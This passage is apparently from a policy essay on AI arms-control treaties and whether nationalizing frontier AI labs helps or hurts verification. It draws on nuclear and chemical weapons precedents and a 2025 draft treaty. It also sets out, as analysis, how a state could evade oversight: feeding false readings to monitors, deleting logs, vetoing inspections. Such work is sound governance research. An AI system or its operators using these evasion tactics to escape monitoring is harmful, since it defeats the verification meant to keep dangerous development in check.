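These are advantages if the government wants to comply. If it doesn't, a clear finding of responsibility may achieve little. Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program, and nobody imposed sanctions. The government would also hold nearly all the evidence about its own lab, including records that a company might have handed over to protect itself.

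State ownership also puts more power in fewer hands. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence gave a state a decisive advantage over other states, it would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over their own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger. Anyone seizing power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some will refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle, especially if they were loyal to one leader or only the leader's circle could use the most capable ones.

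The same change would weaken a treaty. A president who wants to break one today needs engineers, lawyers and managers to help, and any of them can object, resign or go to court. If a small, loyal staff can run the whole project with AI, the treaty depends on the intentions of very few people.

Aschenbrenner trusts existing institutions to handle this. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as writing that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years", through earlier technological revolutions. But those checks have worked partly because leaders needed many people's cooperation, and the coup researchers expect AI to reduce that need. Aschenbrenner's better reply is that a private company with such a system would be dangerous too. Davidson and his colleagues also worry about company chiefs. Still, companies don't command armies, and several competing companies can expose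 or restrain one another.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both government ownership of AI companies and equity stakes in them. He warns that officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that innovation would suffer. This is a weak objection to state control as a way of keeping a treaty, because the treaty is meant to slow frontier AI. His alternative, addressing the risks with rules that apply to everyone, is more relevant because a government that regulates companies it does not own has less reason to excuse their violations.

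### Fewer sites, but more secrets

Belfield proposes consolidating frontier training at a single cluster, which would make inspection much easier. Suppose inspectors can make 24 visits a year. If private developers have 48 large training sites, each site gets a visit every two years, and a training run lasting a few months could easily start and finish between visits. If a state project has four sites, inspectors can visit each one every two months.

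The advantage applies only to sites that a government declares. Iraq hid its bomb program from inspectors by keeping it in undeclared buildings. Belfield also points out that frontier AI involves only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, so private development is already fairly concentrated.

State control could also change what inspectors may see at each site. Katzke and Futerman draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control treaties are so rare. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but a state will refuse it if it also reveals secrets that would help an enemy. A treaty can protect a commercial lab's trade secrets with confidentiality rules, but a lab run by the defence ministry might have war plans, target lists or intelligence on the same computers as its AI work. Few governments would let a rival's inspectors near those.

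On this theory, inspection is most likely to work when inspectors can easily tell forbidden work from permitted work and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the state. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres and would serve no other part of the economy until it succeeded. They add that governments could keep training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI. A civilian state project could maintain that separation, but a project that trained models on the army's own network would not, even if it had few sites.

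Private development also makes public much that a classified project would hide. Companies announce their models, publish financial accounts and advertise for staff. Because they sell access to their models, a rival government can test an American model's abilities for a few thousand dollars. After nationalization, the best model might have no public version to test. Ackerman complains that the public cannot see into private labs, which is largely true, but a state lab could easily be harder to see into.

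### Replacing a commercial race with a national one

Private developers have reasons to hurry, which Belfield lists as competition for customers, pressure from shareholders and the danger of running out of cash. He also notes that companies do not bear all the harm from the risks they create. A state lab can miss a product deadline without going bankrupt. A government that controlled all of a country's frontier development could also stop all of it at once, whereas a company that stops alone may lose its customers to competitors.

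But rival governments may see nationalization as preparation for a military contest. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States race to advanced AI through a program like the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to win the race. Belfield ranks a national project last both at avoiding a race and at keeping the peace, because other states would fear how its owner might use the resulting AI.

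Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear forces, China or Russia might consider a limited attack on American data centres less dangerous than letting the project finish. They might use conventional weapons or a cyberattack, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

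They conclude that both sides should prefer restraint, and illustrate this with a simple game. If both states hold back, each scores 10. If both race, each scores 1. A state that races alone scores 2 and a state that holds back alone scores 0. Let p be the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice when

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. On these scores, a state needs very little trust in its rival. The answer changes quickly with the value of winning. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to think its rival at least 50 percent likely to hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would be better at any level of trust. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because the winner would still risk war, losing control of the AI and losing its own democracy. Aschenbrenner expects the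 winner to dominate every other state.

Nationalization affects a treaty partly by changing p, each side's estimate of the probability that the other means to hold back. If Washington merged its labs under the Pentagon, Beijing would probably lower its estimate. The same merger under a civilian agency, after both countries had signed a treaty and with Chinese inspectors on site, might raise it. Governments have so far discussed national projects mostly as a way to win the AI race, so an assessor should expect nationalization to lower p unless the circumstances clearly suggest otherwise.

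### Protecting models from theft

Theft can also undermine a treaty. If a lab keeps to the cap but a government outside the treaty steals its best model, that government gains an ability that the members had agreed to handle carefully. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and their research is open to sabotage. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a capable state is harder. A state project could vet its staff, guard its buildings and get help from intelligence agencies, which is why Belfield ranks national projects first for security.

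Governments can protect secrets without taking ownership, though. Lockheed Martin, a private company, guards classified aircraft designs. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a forum post, argues that although every modern army depends on electricity, governments mostly remained customers for it because taking over the industry would have been expensive and unnecessary. State ownership does not guarantee secrecy either, since Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project.

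Katzke and Futerman think the security argument is self-defeating. If rivals can steal the project's work, the project will lose the lead that justified it. If they can't, they may feel forced to attack. Concentrating everything at a few guarded sites would make an attack easier, and strict surveillance might drive away some of the best researchers.

Better security would also make compliance harder to check, because the foreign spies it keeps out are one way a rival could learn whether a project was keeping to the treaty. In the earlier worked example, weaker foreign intelligence cut a state project's yearly chance of detection from 32 percent to 19 percent.

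### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government asked a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their answer was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

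The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of work that looked legal. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors to check people as well as meters. They would be foreigners asking questions at every level of a country's industry, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not look for a kind of factory they had never heard of. Inspectors later missed Iraq's magnets for much the same reason.

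Their solution was to take the dangerous work away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. Later they could build power stations that ran on fuel leased from the Authority, which would treat the fuel so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it.

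This arrangement makes violations much easier to recognise. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out where the ore is going. If only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, and the consultants called its opening a "red light" that needed no further evidence. The same applies to a reactor that makes plutonium. In their words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". A government could still hide a mine, but it would have to hide a whole chain of mines, plants and laboratories, which the consultants thought would be impossible.

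They also planned for a government seizing the Authority's plants. International guards could not stop a country from taking a plant in its territory, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations. A seizure would clearly warn the other countries, which could respond by using similar plants on their own soil.

The consultants' reasoning does not support a national AI monopoly. They thought that inspection could not provide security if governments, or companies under their control, were allowed to make bomb materials, and a national AI monopoly would have the same defect. If Washington banned private frontier training and ran its own project, a private cluster in Texas would alert the American police to a violation, but Beijing could not learn from it whether the government's own project was keeping to the cap.

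The plan also depended on trust between Washington and Moscow, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history. The United States would have kept its bombs during the early stages, while other countries opened their territory to surveys for uranium. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, added swift punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted America's bombs destroyed first. According to *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a 2026 forum post, negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved its commission on the subject in 1952.

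Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about new technologies and found that radical plans for international control can win broad support, though that support may be shallow or cynical. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Timing probably also contributed, because only one country had the bomb and the other expected to have it soon.

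### A monopoly on frontier AI

Several writers have proposed something like the Atomic Development Authority for AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Any other large training run would then be a warning sign, whether a company, an army or a nationalized lab was doing it. A treaty partner would not need to prove who had ordered the run or what the model was for.

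Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has too many military uses and the risk of theft is too high. His allied partnership would therefore exclude China, at least until a last phase in which its members would seek agreements with their adversaries. The partnership could reassure its members about one another, but Beijing might see it as little different from a national project.

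The AI chip is the closest equivalent of uranium, but a poor one. In 1946 uranium had only minor commercial uses, so an international body could have taken nearly all of it with little harm to business. Companies around the world now use millions of AI chips to run lawful services, and a commercial data centre may have more chips than a forbidden training run needs. Finding such a data centre would not show that anyone had broken the treaty, so an inspector would again have to ask what it was doing, which the consultants wanted to avoid.

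Belfield's proposal for discouraging chip smuggling might also restore some of the advantage. Makers could limit how fast their chips exchange data with one another. Such chips could still be used to answer customers' questions but would be hard to combine for a very large training run. If only an international body could buy unrestricted chips, a big cluster of them anywhere else would be a violation in itself. The measure would not cover chips already in use, and a country that made its own chips could ignore it. Katzke and Futerman also admit that control would become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence across many smaller sites, or with much less computing power.

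### How inspectors checked state-run nuclear arsenals

The best evidence that a treaty can bind state projects comes from nuclear arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

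The armed forces controlled these arsenals, secrecy laws protected them, and no market penalty applied. State control was therefore compatible with inspection, and it may have helped, because a president could open a military base to foreigners without shareholders' approval. But inspection did not require state ownership of the factory. The American plant with Soviet inspectors at its gate, in Magna, Utah, belonged to a private company, Hercules.

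Other conditions seem to have mattered more. Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large, and each side had been counting the other's by satellite since the 1960s, so inspectors mostly confirmed what was already partly known. Each government also wanted the other to know about its weapons, because they could not deter an enemy who was unaware of them. A state that hoped to surprise its rivals with a superintelligence would want to keep its project secret. The limits also left each country with more than enough warheads to destroy the other, so hiding a few missiles would have made little difference. A single hidden AI project might make a great deal.

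Inspectors could also count missiles without learning how the warheads worked. The treaties never covered warheads in storage, which are smaller and easier to hide than missiles. A data centre is hard to hide, as a silo is, but a trained model is more like a stored warhead, and anyone who has the model can also copy it.

Inspections also depended on politics. For decades Moscow rejected inspections on its territory as spying, and it accepted them only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the cost and danger of the arms race. The system broke down when relations worsened. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Washington had already left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American intelligence had detected the missile years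 earlier, but Russia denied the violation and kept the missile after the treaty ended.

### When state control helps and when it hurts

State control makes a treaty depend more on what the government wants. For example, suppose that, under a government that intends to comply, some private developer attempts a forbidden run in one year out of ten, with the 77 percent chance of detection from the earlier example. The chance of an undetected violation in a given year is then 2.3 percent (0.1 × 0.23). Assume nationalization reduces it to zero.

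Now suppose the government itself wants to cheat. With its own lab, it escapes detection 68 percent of the time. With private developers it has to persuade or compel one first, and refusals, lawsuits and leaks might cut its success to 50 percent. If q is the chance that the government wants to cheat in a given year, state control leaves fewer undetected violations when

0.023 × (1 − q) > 0.18 × q

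which means when q is below about 11 percent. If companies attempt a forbidden run only one year in fifty, the threshold falls to about 2.5 percent. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats every violation as equally harmful, although a forbidden model in an army's hands is probably worse than one in a company's. That omission flatters state control.

State control looks better for a treaty where companies have strong reasons to cheat and the regulator is too weak to stop them. It also helps if a civilian agency runs the project at declared sites that do no military work, because inspectors can then enter without seeing war plans. Private frontier training should be illegal in the same country, so that foreign governments can treat any other large cluster as suspicious. A legislature or court outside the chain of command needs access to the project's records. Rivals are also more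 likely to open their sites if both sides have sites to inspect, as Washington and Moscow did.

State control hurts a treaty when a government nationalizes its labs to win a race, puts the armed forces in charge or classifies the project's existence. The loss of insider reporting matters most in these cases because few other people would know what was happening. A project loyal to one leader is especially risky because the treaty could end in practice if that leader changed his mind. The danger is also greater if only one country has such a project, since its rivals may decide to build their own before agreeing to any inspections.

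An election can replace a cooperative president within months, but a nationalized industry would need years to win back its investors, foreign customers and independent staff. A treaty partner that welcomes a state project because it trusts the current government should therefore estimate q for the governments likely to follow over the life of the treaty.

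## Treaty terms that hold when the state is the developer

An AI treaty that lasts for decades will bind governments nobody can foresee, so its terms have to work even when the government in power wants to cheat. Eight terms could apply to the state itself. Most have precedents in arms control, and the closest precedents for the others are in treaties on torture and bribery.

### Binding the state and declaring its sites

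Negotiators can start by banning governments from doing anything the treaty requires them to ban companies from doing. Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass criminal laws that also cover its citizens abroad, and must keep the banned activities out of "any place under its control", which includes military bases. The convention has no general exemption for national security, but it lists what armies may still do with toxic chemicals, such as research on protection against them. An AI treaty could similarly let an army run existing models but not train one above the cap.

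This wording would cover lawful federal activity, which the American state laws exclude. It would also make attribution easier, because an accuser would have to show that the training run took place on premises the government controlled but would not have to find the order for it. The government could still reply that it had not known about the run and so had not permitted it.

A state can exempt itself from parts of a treaty through decisions made at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the U.S. Senate (1997) made the president tell all other members that it reserved the right to attach them anyway. The U.S. implementing law also lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks may threaten national security. Negotiators of an AI treaty should therefore read each member's implementing law before the treaty takes effect. They should also scrutinize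 the treaty's permitted purposes, because a government could describe a forbidden model as research into defenses against a rival's model.

The next term is a duty to declare military and state-owned computing sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every place where a member stores chemical weapons is open to inspectors and their instruments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed AI equivalent, in a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The draft requires each member to register, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members must update the register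 every 90 days.

Any large undeclared cluster would then be a violation, whoever owned it and whatever it was running. That would make chip records more useful for catching violations by a state, but a government can still leave a site off the list. Syria declared its chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, and inspectors spent years asking about gaps in the declaration. The draft also allows lighter checks at sites sensitive for national security, with more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors. Armies might reject the treaty without this concession, but a state trying to break the cap would probably use one of those sites.

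### Notice of takeovers and orders

A treaty could require a government to notify its partners within perhaps 14 days of nationalizing an AI developer or ordering one to do training work. The details could stay secret. Partners would then know that fines on the firm might no longer deter anything. If a secret order later leaked, the failure to notify would itself be a violation, even if nobody could prove that the training had happened.

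The 2025 draft has no such clause. The closest precedent is an IAEA rule that countries must report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. Iran stopped applying the rule in 2007. In 2009 it admitted that it was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, shortly before Western leaders announced that they had discovered the plant.

The clause has to be narrow, or the important notice would be lost among notices about the Pentagon's routine priority orders. Britain would have to relax the rule that stops companies from disclosing the notices it gives them. Governments might also avoid the clause by phoning a lab chief instead of giving a formal order, and officials could claim that the call was only a conversation.

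One supplement is a regular statement from the lab itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that at least five employees from different divisions sign a declaration that no forbidden research is under way or planned. It rates this as cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator. A government could order the staff to sign, although a sudden refusal by one of them would give treaty partners reason to suspect a violation.

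### Shields, pardons and unlawful orders

A treaty ban on liability shields would require member states to keep prohibited AI training a crime even when the state ordered it. In the United States, that would mean overriding the liability shield in the Defense Production Act.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted an anti-bribery convention in 1997 that requires prosecutors to ignore the national economic interest, relations with other states and the identity of the suspect. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office nevertheless dropped an investigation into the arms maker BAE Systems' contracts with Saudi Arabia, after warnings that the Saudis might stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. Britain's highest court ruled in 2008 that the decision was lawful. A government can thus shield a company simply by not prosecuting it. It can also pardon people, as Pakistan pardoned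 Khan, and no treaty can take away an American president's constitutional power to do so. A rule that the offence never expires would at least let a later government prosecute suspects who had not been pardoned.

The treaty could also give staff a right and a duty to refuse unlawful orders. The right would protect those who refuse from dismissal and prosecution, and the duty would prevent those who obey from pleading that they had no choice. Without the right, engineers would risk prison whether they obeyed or refused. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture creates a duty of this kind by accepting neither war nor a superior's order as a justification for torture.

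The United States joined that convention in 1994. After the attacks of September 2001, Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that its harsh interrogation methods were legal. In 2009 the new attorney general said he would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on that advice in good faith. A government that wanted a forbidden model could likewise give its engineers a legal opinion that the treaty did not apply, and many of them, not being lawyers, would accept it. The treaty could limit this by letting engineers ask an outside panel and denying a good-faith defence to anyone who had not, though secrecy rules would probably keep them from asking.

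### Inspection on request

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory or under its control. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice and must provide access. The convention's executive council can block an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope, but only by a three-quarters majority and within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state can vote.

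Challenge inspection is, on paper, the strongest of the eight terms, because the inspected state's secrecy laws and police cannot block it. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have done so after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018. Instead, they fired missiles at Syrian sites a week after the attack. A request is a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by giving each member a yearly quota of inspections it could use without giving a reason, as New START did for missile bases.

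The inspected state also has the right to protect sensitive installations unrelated to the convention. It could keep inspectors out of a computer room by claiming that the machines hold war plans. In twelve hours, the state could not remove 100,000 chips from a building, but it could stop a training run and delete the logs.

### Penalties agreed in advance and notice of leaving

Governments that need a violator's help tend to find reasons not to punish it. A treaty can reduce this problem by making the penalty automatic unless members vote to stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not use its veto to stop them from returning.

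Britain, France and Germany triggered the Iran nuclear deal's snapback procedure in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise it. An automatic penalty removes the need for a new decision, but each government still has to carry it out. In an AI treaty, the penalty could be a stop on sales of chips and chipmaking machines, which would hurt the state without a court having to decide who gave the order. A state that makes its own chips, or already has enough of them, would lose much less.

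The last term is the notice a state must give before leaving. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty a year. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 on one day's notice, claiming it had served the other 89 days of the required three months in 1993, before it suspended an earlier withdrawal. The 2025 draft requires 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find.

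A long notice period matters because training runs are short. A state that could leave in 90 days could prepare legally, withdraw, and train a forbidden model within the year without breaking the treaty. If the treaty required 12 months' notice, the state would have to wait or break it. But a state that has decided to leave has little reason to destroy its chips first.

### The 2025 draft on state violators

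The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. Both rules apply to governments as well as to anyone in their jurisdiction. It also restricts research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year, so any cap on computing would soon be too high. The restricted subjects include better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across sites to escape monitoring, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research members must monitor and which they must ban. Members may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research.

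The research rules depend on a domestic agency to punish "domestic researchers and organizations", which would be little use against a laboratory run by the same government. To compensate, the draft has Chinese and American officials interview researchers in all member countries and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The researcher's home state may watch the interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct, but its presence would recreate the problem inspectors had in Iraq.

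The draft encourages but does not require members to gather intelligence with their own satellites and spies. Members must not interfere with one another's monitoring or deliberately hide from it. The technical body collects what members share and passes everything it receives to the United States and China, which each run a separate verification effort.

The rule that the technical body must pass on information in full and unfiltered conflicts with the draft's protection of whistleblowers. That protection covers employees, officials, suppliers and their families. Members may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, confidentiality agreements that would silence them are void, and they are offered asylum. The technical body must also protect their identities. But if an American engineer reports a secret American project, the body must pass all of the information to Washington. The draft allows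 anonymous reports, but these would protect the engineer only if their contents did not reveal who sent them. A better rule would keep reports about a government from that government until inspectors had reached the site.

Scher and colleagues set a fast timetable for handling violations. An accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, can then demand more monitoring, order a state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, a member can also take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, milder steps such as trade restrictions and visa bans must come first. The acting state must publish its reasons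 and stop when the threat ends, and the others promise not to retaliate.

### What the 2026 paper proposes for covert state projects

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher, starts from the draft and examines how members could check compliance with the research ban. It lists a secret national project among its three main threats and ranks eight measures against covert work. Whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence on known suspects, intelligence to find unknown ones, and interviews.

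Scher suggests that an international judge approve international search warrants for buildings, files and computers, so that a government can't protect its own project from searches or use them to harass a rival. The host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment. The paper leaves open whether the host could later withdraw that consent.

The sixth measure is a public declaration by national leaders that taking part in forbidden research is a serious offence, "even if directed by a superior". Scher's precedent is a 1973 order by CIA director James Schlesinger, which told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages and included reports of illegal surveillance of Americans. This is good evidence that staff will report misconduct when their chief asks them to, but weaker evidence for a treaty, because Schlesinger was asking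 mostly about his predecessors' decisions. A leader who has ordered a secret project can make the declaration and privately tell staff to ignore it. Engineers could still quote it in their defence, and a leader who refused to make it would worry other governments.

The remaining measures are lie detectors, which Scher admits are unreliable, and sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Stings would work better against private offenders than against states, because a state would likely imprison a foreign agent as a spy for recruiting its engineers to a fake state project.

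According to one study the paper cites, about half of the innovations in two leading models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, too few to detect reliably. Scher guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on people fearing punishment, which staff on a state project would not. If AI systems come to do most of the research, there would also be fewer potential whistleblowers.

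### When the violator is a major power

The draft requires the executive council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection of an American site and China could veto one of a Chinese site. The accused country must also approve the inspectors. The council also needs consensus to impose sanctions or order a country to give up hardware. The two countries most able to build superintelligence could therefore block all these measures, while smaller members would still be subject to them.

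The veto has a practical purpose, since neither country would readily join a treaty that let the other outvote it. Under the chemical weapons rule, neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so in a council of two nobody could stop an inspection that one requested of the other. A fixed quota of inspections as of right would have the same effect, and both governments have some reason to accept it because each would gain the same access that it granted.

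Under the draft, a member acting alone can use only its own sanctions or Protective Actions. The blocked inspection should have filled the large gap between restricting trade and bombing a data centre. If the target is a nuclear power, the draft relies on that state's promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression, which a government breaking the treaty has little reason to keep. Any review of whether the strike was justified would need the attacker's consent if the attacker sat on the council.

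The 2026 paper deliberately leaves the design of the verifying authority to politicians. That is reasonable for a catalogue of methods, but it omits the hardest question, which is who can send inspectors to a military site in Nevada or Gansu when the government refuses. Both texts depend on leaders who fear superintelligence enough to stop themselves. A government would not share that fear if it thought it could control the technology or that its rival was about to win.

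### A banned training run, month by month

Suppose a major power joins a treaty containing all eight terms, with the draft's limits and deadlines where it sets them. Its leading lab has stopped training a model halfway to 10^27 operations. The government secretly orders the lab to finish the model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in a data centre that is already on the register. At the speed assumed in the earlier estimates, the remaining 5 × 10^26 operations take just under four months. The draft would probably count the work as further training of an existing model, which it limits to 10^23 operations. The lab would pass that limit in about 33 minutes.

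| Month | What happens | Clause that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defence ministry issues the order and promises immunity. Two executives refuse and lose their jobs. | Notice of the order, due in 14 days; ban on shields; right to refuse. The state breaks all three in secret. |
| 2 | The ministry takes over the data centre and asks for lighter checks there. Its main rival agrees, because it wants the same for its own bases. | Declaration of military sites. The state complies on paper. |
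| 3 | Training starts, and the ministry feeds false readings to the monitors. | Ban on the state's own training. |
| 4 | A satellite shows the cooling units running at full power day and night. The state says it is running approved models for its navy. | Reply within 36 hours, explanation within five days. |
| 5 | The rival requests an inspection. The state pauses the run for a week and keeps inspectors out of two halls. | Inspection on request, under the chemical weapons rule. |
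| 6 | The inspectors report that they did not get full access. | Automatic penalty, due in 30 days unless members vote against it. |
| 7 | Chip sales to the state stop. The lab finishes the model, and the ministry copies it to other sites. | Penalty on the state. |
| 8 | One of the dismissed executives, now abroad, reveals the order. The state announces that it is leaving. | Whistleblower protection; 12 months' notice of withdrawal. |
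| 20 | The state leaves and keeps its chips. | Duty to give up chips; Protective Actions. |

The rival's best opportunity came in month 2, before training began. Both governments treated the request for lighter checks as routine, though it was the first sign that the ministry had taken over the site. A treaty could require a full physical inspection before any site moves to lighter monitoring, and unannounced repeat visits afterwards. Under the draft's inspection rule, the state would have used its veto in month 5, and the table would contain no formal finding until the executive spoke.

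The table also assumes a favorable case for the treaty, in which somebody notices the cooling units. By the earlier estimate, a state project has a 32 percent chance of being exposed in a year. These clauses might raise that chance, but in many cases nobody would notice the project, and nothing would happen after month 3 until the government chose to reveal the model.

Faster deadlines would bring the penalty forward to month 5, but stopping chip sales cannot halt a run that uses chips the state already has. Of the measures in the draft, only sabotage, a military strike or a remote switch could do that. The draft would let the executive council disable chips remotely, but this again needs the violator's consent. Scher and colleagues also mention a version that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. This version would have worked in month 4 if the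 ministry had not found and removed the switches. It would also let each government destroy much of the other's AI industry during a crisis over Taiwan, and neither seems likely to accept that with only a treaty as assurance.
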